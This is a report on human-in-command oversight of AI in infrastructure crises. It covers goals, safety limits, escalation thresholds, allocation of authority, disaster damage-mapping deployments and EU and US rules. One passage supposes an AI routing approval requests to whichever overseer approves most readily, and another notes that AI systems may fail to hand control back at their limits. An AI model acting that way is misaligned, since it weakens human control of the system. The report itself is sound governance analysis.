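# Human-in-command oversight of AI: setting goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds for crises and disaster recovery

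## What human-in-command oversight means

Human-in-command oversight means that people stay in charge of an AI system without approving each of its actions. They set the system's goals and its safety limits, which hold whatever the goal. They also set its rules of engagement (written rules on which actions it may take, and under what conditions) and its escalation thresholds (conditions at which it must pass a decision to a person). The AI acts on its own within those bounds. The commander is the person or body entitled to set and change the bounds, and may well be a civilian, such as the head of a water company or a minister.

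*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) illustrates the idea with a military commander who sends a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles across a stretch of ocean. One person can't steer them all, and anyone watching a vehicle cross deep, empty water would soon stop paying attention. But a vehicle can still damage a protected reef or stray into a foreign state's waters, so the commander has to think through these risks before launch. The orders might name the area to survey, put the reef and the foreign waters off limits, and require a vehicle to alert a person when another ship comes near. The vehicles then choose their own course within those orders.

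Devitt calls such orders an "advance control directive", after the advance care directive in which patients state what treatment they want once they can no longer choose. Devitt argues that people cannot speed up careful deliberation under pressure, so they should deliberate beforehand when a machine will act faster than they can follow, or so slowly that they lose interest. Devitt also wants them to rehearse in simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, until they know what they are authorising. The chapter proposes this for weapons and leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

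### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. The modes, which include human-in-command, differ in what the person does and when.

| Mode | What the person does | When | Use that Sharma and Pursiainen propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human-out-of-the-loop) | Nothing in routine operation; the system runs within built-in constraints and fallbacks | Only beforehand, in design | Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds |
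| Human-on-the-loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take over | While the AI acts | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves or refuses the action | Before the AI carries it out | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and escalation thresholds | Before the AI acts, and again when it hands a decision back | Crisis management and disaster recovery |

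These forms of oversight differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the AI waits, while with a human on the loop it carries on. Under human-in-command, it carries on until it reaches a threshold. The outcome then depends on the fallback, meaning what the system does when it hits a limit, loses contact or gets no answer.

Human-in-command oversight and full automation are more alike than they look in the table. In both, the AI acts without approval, within limits that people set in advance. The modes differ in what those limits cover and who owns them. Under full automation, a designer sets limits that keep a machine within its physical tolerances, and these can stay the same for years. A commander's limits may determine who waits longest for help, which is a political choice, and the commander may need to change them within hours. Sharma and Pursiainen assign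 human-in-command oversight to crises for this reason, arguing that large failures force strategic trade-offs for which somebody has to answer politically, legally and ethically.

Their article is a conceptual argument based on law, technical standards and crisis research. It reports no experiment, and nobody has tested the proposed match between human-in-command and disaster recovery by comparing the four modes in practice. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI does worst in novel situations that go beyond its training, yet they choose a mode for those situations in which people do not approve each action. The two claims are consistent only if people keep the novel part of the problem (what to aim for, whom to put first) and the AI gets the part that still resembles its training. This requires someone who can tell the two parts apart during the crisis.

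### Where the term comes from

"Human-in-command" originally had a much broader meaning. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an EU advisory body made up of employers, trade unions and other civil groups. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion written on the committee's own initiative and adopted on 31 May 2017, dealt with AI's effects on work, consumption and society. In the EESC's press release, its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a human-in-command approach that went beyond technical control. People should also decide "if, when and how AI is used" in everyday life, such as whether they want machines to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. In this version, more or less all of society is in command, and it chooses which tasks to hand over in the first place.

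Even Muller did not always use the phrase the same way. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reported later remarks in which Muller tied being "in command" to a person's ability to explain why the machine made a decision. The EESC (2019) returned in a position paper to the broad version, in which people retain control over machines "at all times".

Later writers copy the definition of human-in-command from a footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to draft ethics guidelines. The footnote defines human-in-command as the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", which covers its effects on the economy and society as well as legal and ethical questions. People must also be able to decide whether a given situation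 calls for the system, and how to use it there. This can include deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, or ensuring that they can override it. The same footnote defines human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every decision cycle, and describes this as often neither possible nor desirable.

The guidelines were not binding, but they included the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A commander who will not approve each action during a crisis therefore has more of this work to do beforehand.

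Sharma and Pursiainen's definition is narrower and more usable, because it turns an attitude towards technology into four things that a person can write down. They base their four modes on recent handbook chapters about human-centred AI and on international technical standards. Their definition leaves out the choice not to use the AI, which a commander in a real emergency needs as much as any threshold, but it doesn't rule that choice out.

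### One label for opposite arrangements

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-in-command" to mean something close to the reverse. In one of its examples, an AI predicts safety risks in a clinical trial, and a researcher reviews the predictions, then approves, modifies or rejects the AI's recommendations. In the other, a loan officer approves or overrides the AI's decision on a credit application. Both would count as human-in-the-loop in the table above.

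The mismatch matters most for the highest risks. Kandikatla and Radeljić match oversight to risk, with humans on the loop for lower risks, in the loop for medium ones, and in command for the highest, where the AI is strictly a decision-support tool. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for human-in-command in the gravest situations, but they have the AI act. Two organisations could read the two papers, agree that a dam failure calls for human-in-command, and build one system that only advises and another that acts. Kandikatla and Radeljić's paper itself uses both senses of the term. Its introduction describes human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, with defence and public policy as examples, and its loan officer can also suspend the AI on signs of systematic bias.

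In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025) use "human-in-command" to mean that the AI drafts a complete answer and a person must approve it before it goes out. This is one of six modes they identified in the public documentation of three business software platforms. Their example is a feature of Salesforce's Agentforce that writes replies to customers, which a service worker sends with one click or edits first. In their human-in-the-loop mode, the AI works alone and calls a person when it is unsure, which is very close to an escalation threshold. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also places escalation policies under human-in-the-loop, along with fallback mechanisms and preset operating constraints.

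"The loop" has never had a single meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces several uses of the term that have become mixed. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training. A training card for British defence staff, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, shows how much the answer depends on where one draws the loop. In its example, a pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires a missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out the intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the missile's guidance. Similarly, a person commanding an AI is in the loop for the plan but not for most of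 the actions.

From here on, this report uses "human-in-command" in its operational sense: people set goals, limits, rules of engagement and thresholds, and the AI acts within them without needing approval for each action. If a person must approve each action first, the system is human-in-the-loop, even if it is marketed under another name.

If a utility's tender asks for "human-in-command" software without defining the term, two very different products can comply. One proposes actions and waits for a person to approve them, while the other operates equipment by itself within limits. A utility that wanted the second but got the first will find proposals piling up in an emergency, each needing staff attention. The opposite mistake is worse, because equipment will operate without approval when staff believed it could not. The utility can easily avoid both mistakes by requiring bidders to list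 every action the system can take without a person's approval and to describe what it does when no one responds.

Whether a system is labelled human-in-the-loop or human-in-command determines what a regulator inspects. Approval records are the obvious evidence for human-in-the-loop, but under human-in-command most actions will have none, and the evidence is the limits, the thresholds and the record of who set them. Some definitions of oversight fit human-in-command poorly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it concentrates on oversight in real time. A commander who set the rules days earlier and is now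 off duty does not meet that definition, so someone on shift has to.

Human-in-command oversight depends on two of the flawed assumptions listed in the same EDPS document: that a system will stay within predetermined conditions, and that it will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Systems often fail to detect when they have reached their limits. Even one that detects high uncertainty may continue if nobody has built in an explicit way to hand over. A written threshold is therefore no evidence that the system will hand over control. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight that is clearly defined, properly documented, and backed by training and technical safeguards.

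Having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful oversight either. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes a UK parliamentary committee's view that a human's mere presence in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and adds that a reviewer also needs the permission and the practical power to act in the time available. The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems but, as Sharma and Pursiainen read it, does not forbid fully automated operation.

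### Several modes in one system

Sharma and Pursiainen treat the four modes as ideal types that can run at the same time for different functions in one system. They expect systems to switch between modes as risk, time pressure and the operators' mental load change. For example, a power grid could balance its load automatically, forecast maintenance with a person on the loop, and require a person's approval before it reconfigures a line.

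Their table places restoring service under human-in-the-loop and disaster recovery under human-in-command, although restoring service is a large part of disaster recovery. The two modes can be combined, because a commander who sets the bounds for the whole recovery can also require that certain actions always have a person's approval. An escalation threshold can then be seen as a temporary change of mode, in which the AI asks for approval on one decision and afterwards returns to acting on its own. Devitt describes a working example in the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean autonomously and switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision.

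*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such mixtures for AI agents in general. People can't approve every action once an agent carries out long chains of them, so the deploying organisation should combine modes and fit the points of intervention to each action's risk and reversibility. The British training card adds that human involvement can change during an operation, so a fixed label for the system soon becomes misleading. It is safer to record the mode for each kind of action, along with the event that changes it.

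Modes also shift over months or years, usually towards less human involvement. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described human-in-the-loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human-on-the-loop. One participant backed human-in-the-loop for the energy industry, with some elements on the loop, and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The Singapore document likewise says autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", through demonstrated reliability.

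Checking a system less often as it builds a good record is sensible for routine work, but it transfers badly to emergencies. The system builds that record mostly in normal conditions, and a crisis changes those conditions, often within hours. A year of good maintenance forecasts is a fair reason to check the forecasts less often, but it is weak evidence of how the same system will behave when half the sensors are down.

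## Deciding which crisis tasks suit it

In the classic definition, which Sharma and Pursiainen trace to research from 1963, a crisis combines a grave threat, little time to respond, and uncertainty about what is happening. The threat is a reason to have a person approve each action, but the shortage of time is a reason to let the AI act without waiting. Uncertainty is a reason to distrust rules written before the crisis, which is a particular problem for human-in-command oversight because it depends on such rules.

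Infrastructure failures also spread. When a power line fails, its current moves to neighbouring lines. If these overload, protective equipment disconnects them too, and the remaining lines carry even more. Water pumps and phone masts then lose power, and without phone masts the electricity company struggles to reach its crews and remotely controlled switches. Safety researchers call such events "normal accidents", because small faults will sooner or later grow into large ones in a system whose parts depend so tightly on each other. Sharma and Pursiainen single out electricity and communications as hubs from which failures escalate. If an AI operates the network, its own small mistake or failure to act can also start a cascade.

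Suppose a storm has cut power to 200,000 of an electricity company's customers. The company's AI dispatches 60 repair crews, flies inspection drones and switches lines remotely, and it proposes 1,000 actions an hour. Three duty officers are on shift under one commander. If the officers had to approve every action, each would get about 333 proposals an hour, or one every 11 seconds. They could click "approve" at that rate, but they couldn't check much. If a proper check took one minute, the three of them could clear 180 proposals an hour, and the other 820 would wait while customers remained without power.

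The company doesn't have to choose a single mode for all 1,000 actions, though. It can sort them by task.

### Five questions to ask of each task

Sharma and Pursiainen list the factors that should guide the choice of mode: the task's complexity, its risk, the consequences of error, legal and ethical requirements, response time, the operators' mental load, and what humans and machines each do well. They don't rank these factors or give cut-offs. Five questions, asked in order, cover most of these factors and lead to a decision.

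Whether a person has time to approve each action depends partly on the hazard. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google's systems can forecast cyclones up to 15 days ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. For earthquakes the system has only seconds, because it detects the first waves through people's phones and must send the alert before the more destructive waves arrive. A person can easily approve a cyclone warning ten days ahead, but waiting for approval would make an earthquake alert too late to be useful. Better forecasts allow more time for approval. Google's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives officials an extra day to decide.

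Whether people have time to approve each action also depends on how many actions there are, as the storm example shows. If they have time, human-in-the-loop oversight is possible, and the remaining questions determine whether it is worth the delay. If they don't, the options are full automation, a human on the loop and human-in-command. When the system must respond within milliseconds, only full automation is possible.

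*Can a mistake be undone?* A crew sent to the wrong street loses an hour, but if the AI puts current through a line that a crew is repairing, someone may die. The company can more readily let the AI act, with a person on the loop or in command, if its mistakes are reversible. Otherwise, approval beforehand is usually better. The company also has to consider that delay can do irreversible harm, for instance to a customer who depends on a breathing machine at home. If a mistake would be irreversible and there is no time for approval, the company should either automate the task with thoroughly tested safeguards or not give it to the AI.

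Human-in-command oversight needs a commander who can describe an acceptable outcome in advance, clearly enough for somebody else to check it. When people can recognise a good outcome but can't specify it, human-in-the-loop is the better mode. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, spent six months testing an AI assistant that drafts answers for displaced people in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored each answer on whether it was safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. A trained person can judge these qualities in a particular answer but would struggle to write them down as rules. Annan (2026) reports in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that the share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, so roughly one in four still failed. The organisation therefore had a person handle every response and kept the most sensitive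 questions away from the model. Staff still reported working about 70% faster.

*Can the limits be enforced?* If the AI can exceed a limit, the commander is relying on it not to. Sharma and Pursiainen point to two sources for firmer limits. The EU AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and an international technical report on functional safety describes placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. On the storm-hit network, such a safeguard could be a lock that blocks all commands to a switch while a crew is working on the line. If the company can't enforce its limits, it should require approval for each action, whatever the earlier answers were. If there is no time for approval, people should do the task themselves.

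*Does the choice need a politically accountable person?* Someone has to be accountable for which district waits longest for power, for example. That person can often make such a choice once, as a rule for all cases, and leave the AI to apply it, which favours human-in-command oversight. If the cases differ too much for one rule, or each is grave enough to need its own decision, that person should decide case by case with the AI as an adviser, which is human-in-the-loop oversight.

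Human-in-command therefore suits tasks where actions come too fast for people to approve each one, most mistakes can be reversed, people can say beforehand what they want, equipment or software can enforce the limits, and one rule can settle any political choice.

### Seven tasks compared

| Task | Time to approve each action? | Can a mistake be undone? | Can people state acceptable outcomes in advance? | Can limits be enforced? | Needs a politically accountable person? | Mode |
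|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid balancing within milliseconds | No | Often, but it may start a cascade | Yes, as ranges for voltage and frequency | Yes, by separate protective equipment | No | Fully automated |
| Damage assessment from images | For the finished map, but not for each building | Yes, until someone acts on the map | Partly, as tolerable error rates | Yes, if the AI can only produce a map | No | Human-in-the-loop for releasing the map |
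| Public alerts | Usually, but not for earthquakes | No; a correction won't reach everyone | Only for standard warnings | Yes, with fixed wording and areas | Sometimes | Human-in-the-loop; fully automated for earthquakes |
| Crew dispatch | Not in a large outage | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in the dispatch software | Only for the order of priority | Human-in-command |
| Evacuation orders | Usually | No | Rarely | Yes, if the AI cannot issue orders | Yes | Human-in-the-loop |
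| Rationing of scarce supplies | Rarely for each delivery | Partly | Yes, once someone has decided who comes first | Yes, through caps on stock | Yes, for the rule | Human-in-command |
| Emergency cash aid | Often for the start, rarely for each payment | Hardly; people spend the money | Yes: who qualifies, how much, and when | Yes, through payment caps | Yes, for the rule | Human-in-command, with a person approving the start |

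The table describes typical cases, and a different hazard or a shortage of staff can change an answer.

How well human approval works depends on what the approver knows. After Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, of where high winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the case from the account of Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. A human was fully in the loop, since nothing went out until the manager published it, but the county needed someone who knew enough meteorology to spot the mistake. Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, Bittle writes, though Myers and other experts think its use is already widespread.

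Cash aid can be split into a decision that needs approval and routine work that doesn't. In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly sent money to people at risk of flooding in Nigeria's Kogi State. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026) reports that the charity's team combined flood forecasts, including data from Google's AI, with local knowledge to decide when to pay. It paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, and the flood peaked on 21 October. Even the last payments came more than two weeks before the peak, so the team had time to decide when payments should begin. An AI could then make the individual payments under fixed rules on who gets how much, although the Nigerian case did not test this.

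The table leaves out the remote switching of lines, which is both service restoration and disaster recovery and so calls for two modes. The company can combine them by assigning a mode to each type of action. The AI sends crews and drones under the commander's rules without asking for approval, but a duty officer must approve any switching that puts current into a line people might be touching. At one minute per check, this works if the AI proposes no more than 180 such operations an hour. Above that rate, the company has to restore power more slowly, bring in more officers, or fit locks that make individual approval unnecessary.

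### What AI has done in recent disasters

The best-documented deployments of AI in disaster response are in damage assessment. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab mapped damaged buildings across about 2,300 square kilometres. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An analyst outlines a few intact and damaged buildings on an image taken after the disaster. A small model trains on that one image, labels every pixel, and calculates what share of each building looks damaged. One round takes an hour or two. The lab trains a new model for each scene because models trained on past disasters lose accuracy on new ones.

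In Jamaica, the AI marked buildings as damaged, while people supplied the examples, checked a sample of the results, and made every decision about where to send help. In the town of Black River, the model found 96% of the damaged buildings in the sample, and 82% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. In Montego Bay the figures were 86% and 71%, so nearly three in ten flagged buildings were intact. Cloud hid 65,000 of Black River's 110,000 buildings, and the map marked them as unknown. Cloud had also delayed the same lab's work after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 (Newsday, 2025).

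These accuracy figures are probably too high, because the checkers looked at the same kind of overhead image as the model and didn't visit the buildings. For an earlier map, made after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, outside researchers compared the lab's results with the real condition of health facilities. The map rarely marked an undamaged facility as damaged, but it identified only 43% of the damaged ones, partly because the method doesn't count rubble outside a building's outline. When the researchers looked at areas instead of single buildings, the figure rose to 71%. A map like this can help a commander choose which neighbourhoods to search first, but it is a poor basis for letting an AI refuse help to a particular address. Robinson and colleagues describe their maps as aids to prioritisation that don't replace checks on the ground.

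When damage maps are repeated, apparent recovery can also be an error. After Cyclone Gezani hit Toamasina in Madagascar, the lab estimated 23,000 damaged buildings from images taken in February 2026 and 13,000 from images taken in March, which covered a smaller area. Many buildings marked as damaged in February were marked as undamaged in March. Some of these changes may have been repair or cleanup and others only disagreement between the two models, but the lab couldn't tell which. An AI that moved crews away from a district whenever buildings there appeared to recover would sometimes be acting on mapping errors.

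The earthquakes that struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026 show how much early estimates can change. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran RAPIDA, a system that combines AI damage detection in satellite images with models of the shaking and the buildings. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that the system had a first analysis ready for the government within hours, whereas traditional assessments take weeks or months. On 29 June it estimated 1.2 million tonnes of rubble, with a warning that inspectors had yet to confirm the figure in the field. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes. RAPIDA's results helped decide which municipalities came first and where engineers went, but government ministries and UNDP staff wrote the recovery plans. If an AI had been authorised to hire trucks and reserve dump sites from the June figure,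 it would have arranged little more than half of what the later estimate required.

Several groups mapped the Venezuelan damage independently. Microsoft's lab flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings along one stretch of coast. The dataset *2026 Venezuela earthquake* combines up to three AI damage maps, including one from Microsoft and one based on radar. It assigns more confidence where the maps agree, and volunteers then check the result. This approach is sensible because buildings on which the maps disagree are obvious candidates for human review.

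Drones give a closer view than satellites. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), by Manzini, Perali and Murphy, describes a model that Florida's response teams used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time, and people inspected every result before emergency managers received it. On disasters it had not seen in training, the model scored 0.55 on a scale where perfect is 1 and random guessing gives about 0.18. Its performance fell by at least 39% when the building outlines on the map didn't line up with the drone images, and staff had to correct the alignment by hand. Use of the tool is still spreading. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) reports 125 trained responders from 63 agencies, and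 quotes a developer who says the tool takes minutes to do assessments that used to take 18 to 24 hours. Manzini and colleagues say they have not yet measured how the tool affects the response itself.

In all of these deployments, the AI described the damage and people decided what to do about it. The AI never sent a crew, moved supplies or operated equipment by itself, so none of the deployments is an example of human-in-command oversight in the operational sense. They are useful evidence about the storm company's inspection drones, much weaker evidence about its dispatching, and no evidence about whether an AI can safely switch lines.

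### Rules written before a surprise

Commanders base goals, limits and thresholds on what they expect to happen, so these are least reliable in the unexpected events for which Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human-in-command oversight.

The kinds of surprise that Sharma and Pursiainen describe make the difficulty worse. People know that they don't fully understand some risks, but they fail to recognise others even when the facts are familiar, and some they can't imagine at all. In some crises, cause and effect become clear only afterwards, or never. An AI without adequate rules for the conditions it meets may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Sharma and Pursiainen's evidence for this is two reviews of AI failures, from 2020 and 2024, which reveal little about the models of late 2026. But a better model wouldn't remove the objection, because it would still follow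 limits that people wrote for a different crisis.

Manzini and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that human oversight is the only practical safeguard for now, because disasters inherently produce data unlike the data a model was trained on. They could follow their own advice because they had only 415 buildings to inspect, but they describe their team's manual oversight as unsustainable for wider use. Three duty officers facing 1,000 actions an hour could not manage it. Defenders of human-in-command have three other answers to this problem.

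A safety limit can name an outcome without naming its cause. "No line goes live while someone is working on it" protects a crew whether the line was brought down by wind, ice, sabotage or something nobody has thought of. Limits like this still work in many new kinds of disaster, because these mostly injure people in familiar ways. But the system needs data on where the crews are, and a storm that knocks out phone masts may cut that off. The company can treat missing information as a reason to stop, much as the Jamaican maps marked cloud-covered buildings as unknown rather than intact. This keeps people safe but slows the recovery.

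Limits on outcomes fail when an unexpected event changes which outcomes are worth having. Suppose the commander has put hospitals first, and then flooding forces one hospital to move its patients to a school. The AI will keep working to restore power to the empty building, even though it has broken no limit and nothing has malfunctioned.

The second answer is that a commander who learns of the move can revise the rules. This fully solves the problem of the empty hospital if someone notices and has time to act. If noticing and rewriting take half an hour, the AI will have proposed another 500 actions under the old rules. That delay hardly matters in a recovery that lasts for weeks, so revision works well there. It works poorly while the disaster is still spreading, because a cascade can run its course in a few minutes and people under stress judge less well.

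Finally, other modes can take over. Automatic protection can handle events that unfold in milliseconds, and a duty officer can approve decisions that no longer fit the rules. Switching to officer approval requires something to recognise that the rules no longer fit, and the AI may not. An officer could also order the switch after seeing that crews' reports contradict the AI's picture of the network.

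Even when somebody makes the switch in time, a surprise tends to make many actions unusual at once. If 400 of the storm's 1,000 hourly actions needed approval, the three officers could clear 180 an hour, and the backlog would grow by 220 every hour. Handing decisions back to people works only if the AI also slows down, for example by letting crews finish their current jobs and leaving lines as they are until an officer answers. Some customers would then wait longer for power. The commander can decide before the storm how much delay to accept, without knowing what the surprise will be.

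## Assigning authority and responsibility

Someone has to be responsible for a decision like that, and the electricity company should settle who before a storm arrives. Before it runs the AI, it should name who holds each of six powers. The division below would suit this company, though the hours and minutes are only illustrative.

| Power | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and priorities | The board before the storm season; the commander during a storm | The commander works within the board's policy on who comes first |
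| Tightening a limit | The commander, the safety officer or any duty officer; a crew leader for the crew's own site | Takes effect at once; the commander reviews it within an hour |
| Relaxing a limit | The commander, with the safety officer's signature | In writing, with a reason and an end time; never beyond what the law or the supplier's specification allows |
| Stopping the AI | The same people who may tighten, over the same area | Restarting counts as relaxing |
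| Standing in for the commander | A named deputy, then a second one | After a handover, or after ten minutes without an answer |
| Renewing emergency authority | The board | Otherwise it ends after 72 hours |

The safety officer role comes from the Incident Command System, which US agencies use to organise disaster response. In that system, an incident commander sets the objectives and a separate safety officer can stop an unsafe act immediately. The storm company needs the same split because ministers and journalists will be asking its commander when power will return. The second signature on a relaxed limit should come from someone who won't be blamed for a slow recovery.

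A deputy needs the commander's full powers, and only one person should hold them at a time. If neither deputy answers, the limits stay unchanged. The AI shouldn't choose whom it asks, because if it can send a request to any of several people, it may favour whoever approves most readily, even though no one designed it to.

Emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergency. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 makes emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, although ministers can make new ones. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can also extend it, which is why the table assigns renewal to the board. When the 72 hours run out, the AI should finish or safely abandon what it is doing and return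 to its normal limits.

### Why more people can tighten than relax

The company has 60 crew leaders, three duty officers and a commander, 64 people in all. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of noticing a given danger. If only the commander can tighten a limit, the chance that someone acts is 5%. If all 64 can, it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

The same arithmetic works against the company when people relax limits. Suppose each of the 64 has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that a limit is safe to remove. If any one of them could remove it, the chance of a wrong removal would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Requiring signatures from two people who judge independently lowers it to 0.01%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse"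 in 2016. Real people are less independent than the calculation assumes, since one wrong map can mislead all 64, so the difference between the two rules is probably smaller.

Needless tightening will be common too, by the same calculation. The resulting delay is usually recoverable, but not for a customer whose breathing machine is running on a battery. For this reason, a crew leader's power is confined to the crew's own site, and the commander must review each change quickly. These changes should not lapse automatically, because a limit would then relax without anyone deciding that it should.

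When a change is hard to classify, a practical test is whether it lets the AI do something it could not do before. If so, it is a relaxation. Moving a hospital down the priority list permits no new action, but it shifts harm from one group to another, so it is a change to the goals. Weakening a duty to act is also a relaxation, even though the AI does less as a result. An example is extending the AI's deadline for restoring a dialysis clinic from two hours to four.

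### One commander or a committee

If three people are each right nine times in ten and judge independently, their majority verdict will be right about 97% of the time. But they will take longer than one person, and each can blame the other two afterwards. A committee is therefore better suited to decisions that can wait, such as setting goals and limits for the storm season, and a single commander to decisions during a storm.

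The US military already divides authority over autonomous weapons between senior officials and field commanders. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly US defence bill, describes the procedure in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. A commander in the field then decides on its use. For an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews, but the department must tell Congress within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration.

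Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department doesn't have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected. The storm company can close the same gap by treating every extension of a relaxed limit as a new relaxation, which requires new signatures and a copy to the board.

A single commander is harder to appoint when several organisations share the response. The Incident Command System lets them form a unified command, which agrees on one set of objectives while one operations chief directs the work. If a power company and a water company shared an AI, they could set its goals jointly, but they would still need one person who could change its limits at any hour.

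### What the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, some of this allocation will become a legal duty. The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as amended and published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state".

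Switching off the AI's server on a damaged network could interrupt a switching sequence and leave current on a line that the next step would have disconnected. The company and its supplier therefore have to agree beforehand on the safe state in which the AI leaves the equipment.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so human-in-command oversight can satisfy it, provided the duty officers hold these powers for as long as the system runs.

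The Act calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but only in a recital. *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, includes the qualifier "where appropriate". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty of its own. A utility that wants such constraints should therefore write them into the contract.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Companies are most likely to neglect the requirement for authority. A duty officer who is fully trained but needs a manager's permission to stop the system doesn't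 have that authority.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system is treated as its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A commander who relaxes a limit within the range the provider planned for shouldn't trigger this rule, but going beyond that range could if it affects the system's compliance. The company should get the range in writing before it buys the system.

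A few days before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and lifts.

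The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The storm company's AI probably qualifies because it switches power lines, though planning drone flights alone probably wouldn't qualify it. Since the AI does both, the company would be wise to treat the whole system as high-risk. No one can enforce these duties against the company for another year, and a storm could easily hit before then.

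### American guidance for infrastructure

The US has no equivalent law. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on AI connected to the computers that run physical equipment. It advises operators to keep a person in the loop for important decisions and make sure the plant can run safely when the AI fails, and it warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. For line switching, where the storm company already requires an officer's approval, the guidance is stricter than human-in-command oversight, but it does not rule out using an AI to dispatch crews.

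The Department of Homeland Security's older *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), also voluntary, assigns duties more directly, dividing them among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. A later executive order, of 2 June 2026, aims instead to protect infrastructure from AI-related cyber risk, according to Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It*. American utilities are therefore left to make most of the appointments in the table above without a rule requiring them.

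### The unsettled law on weapons

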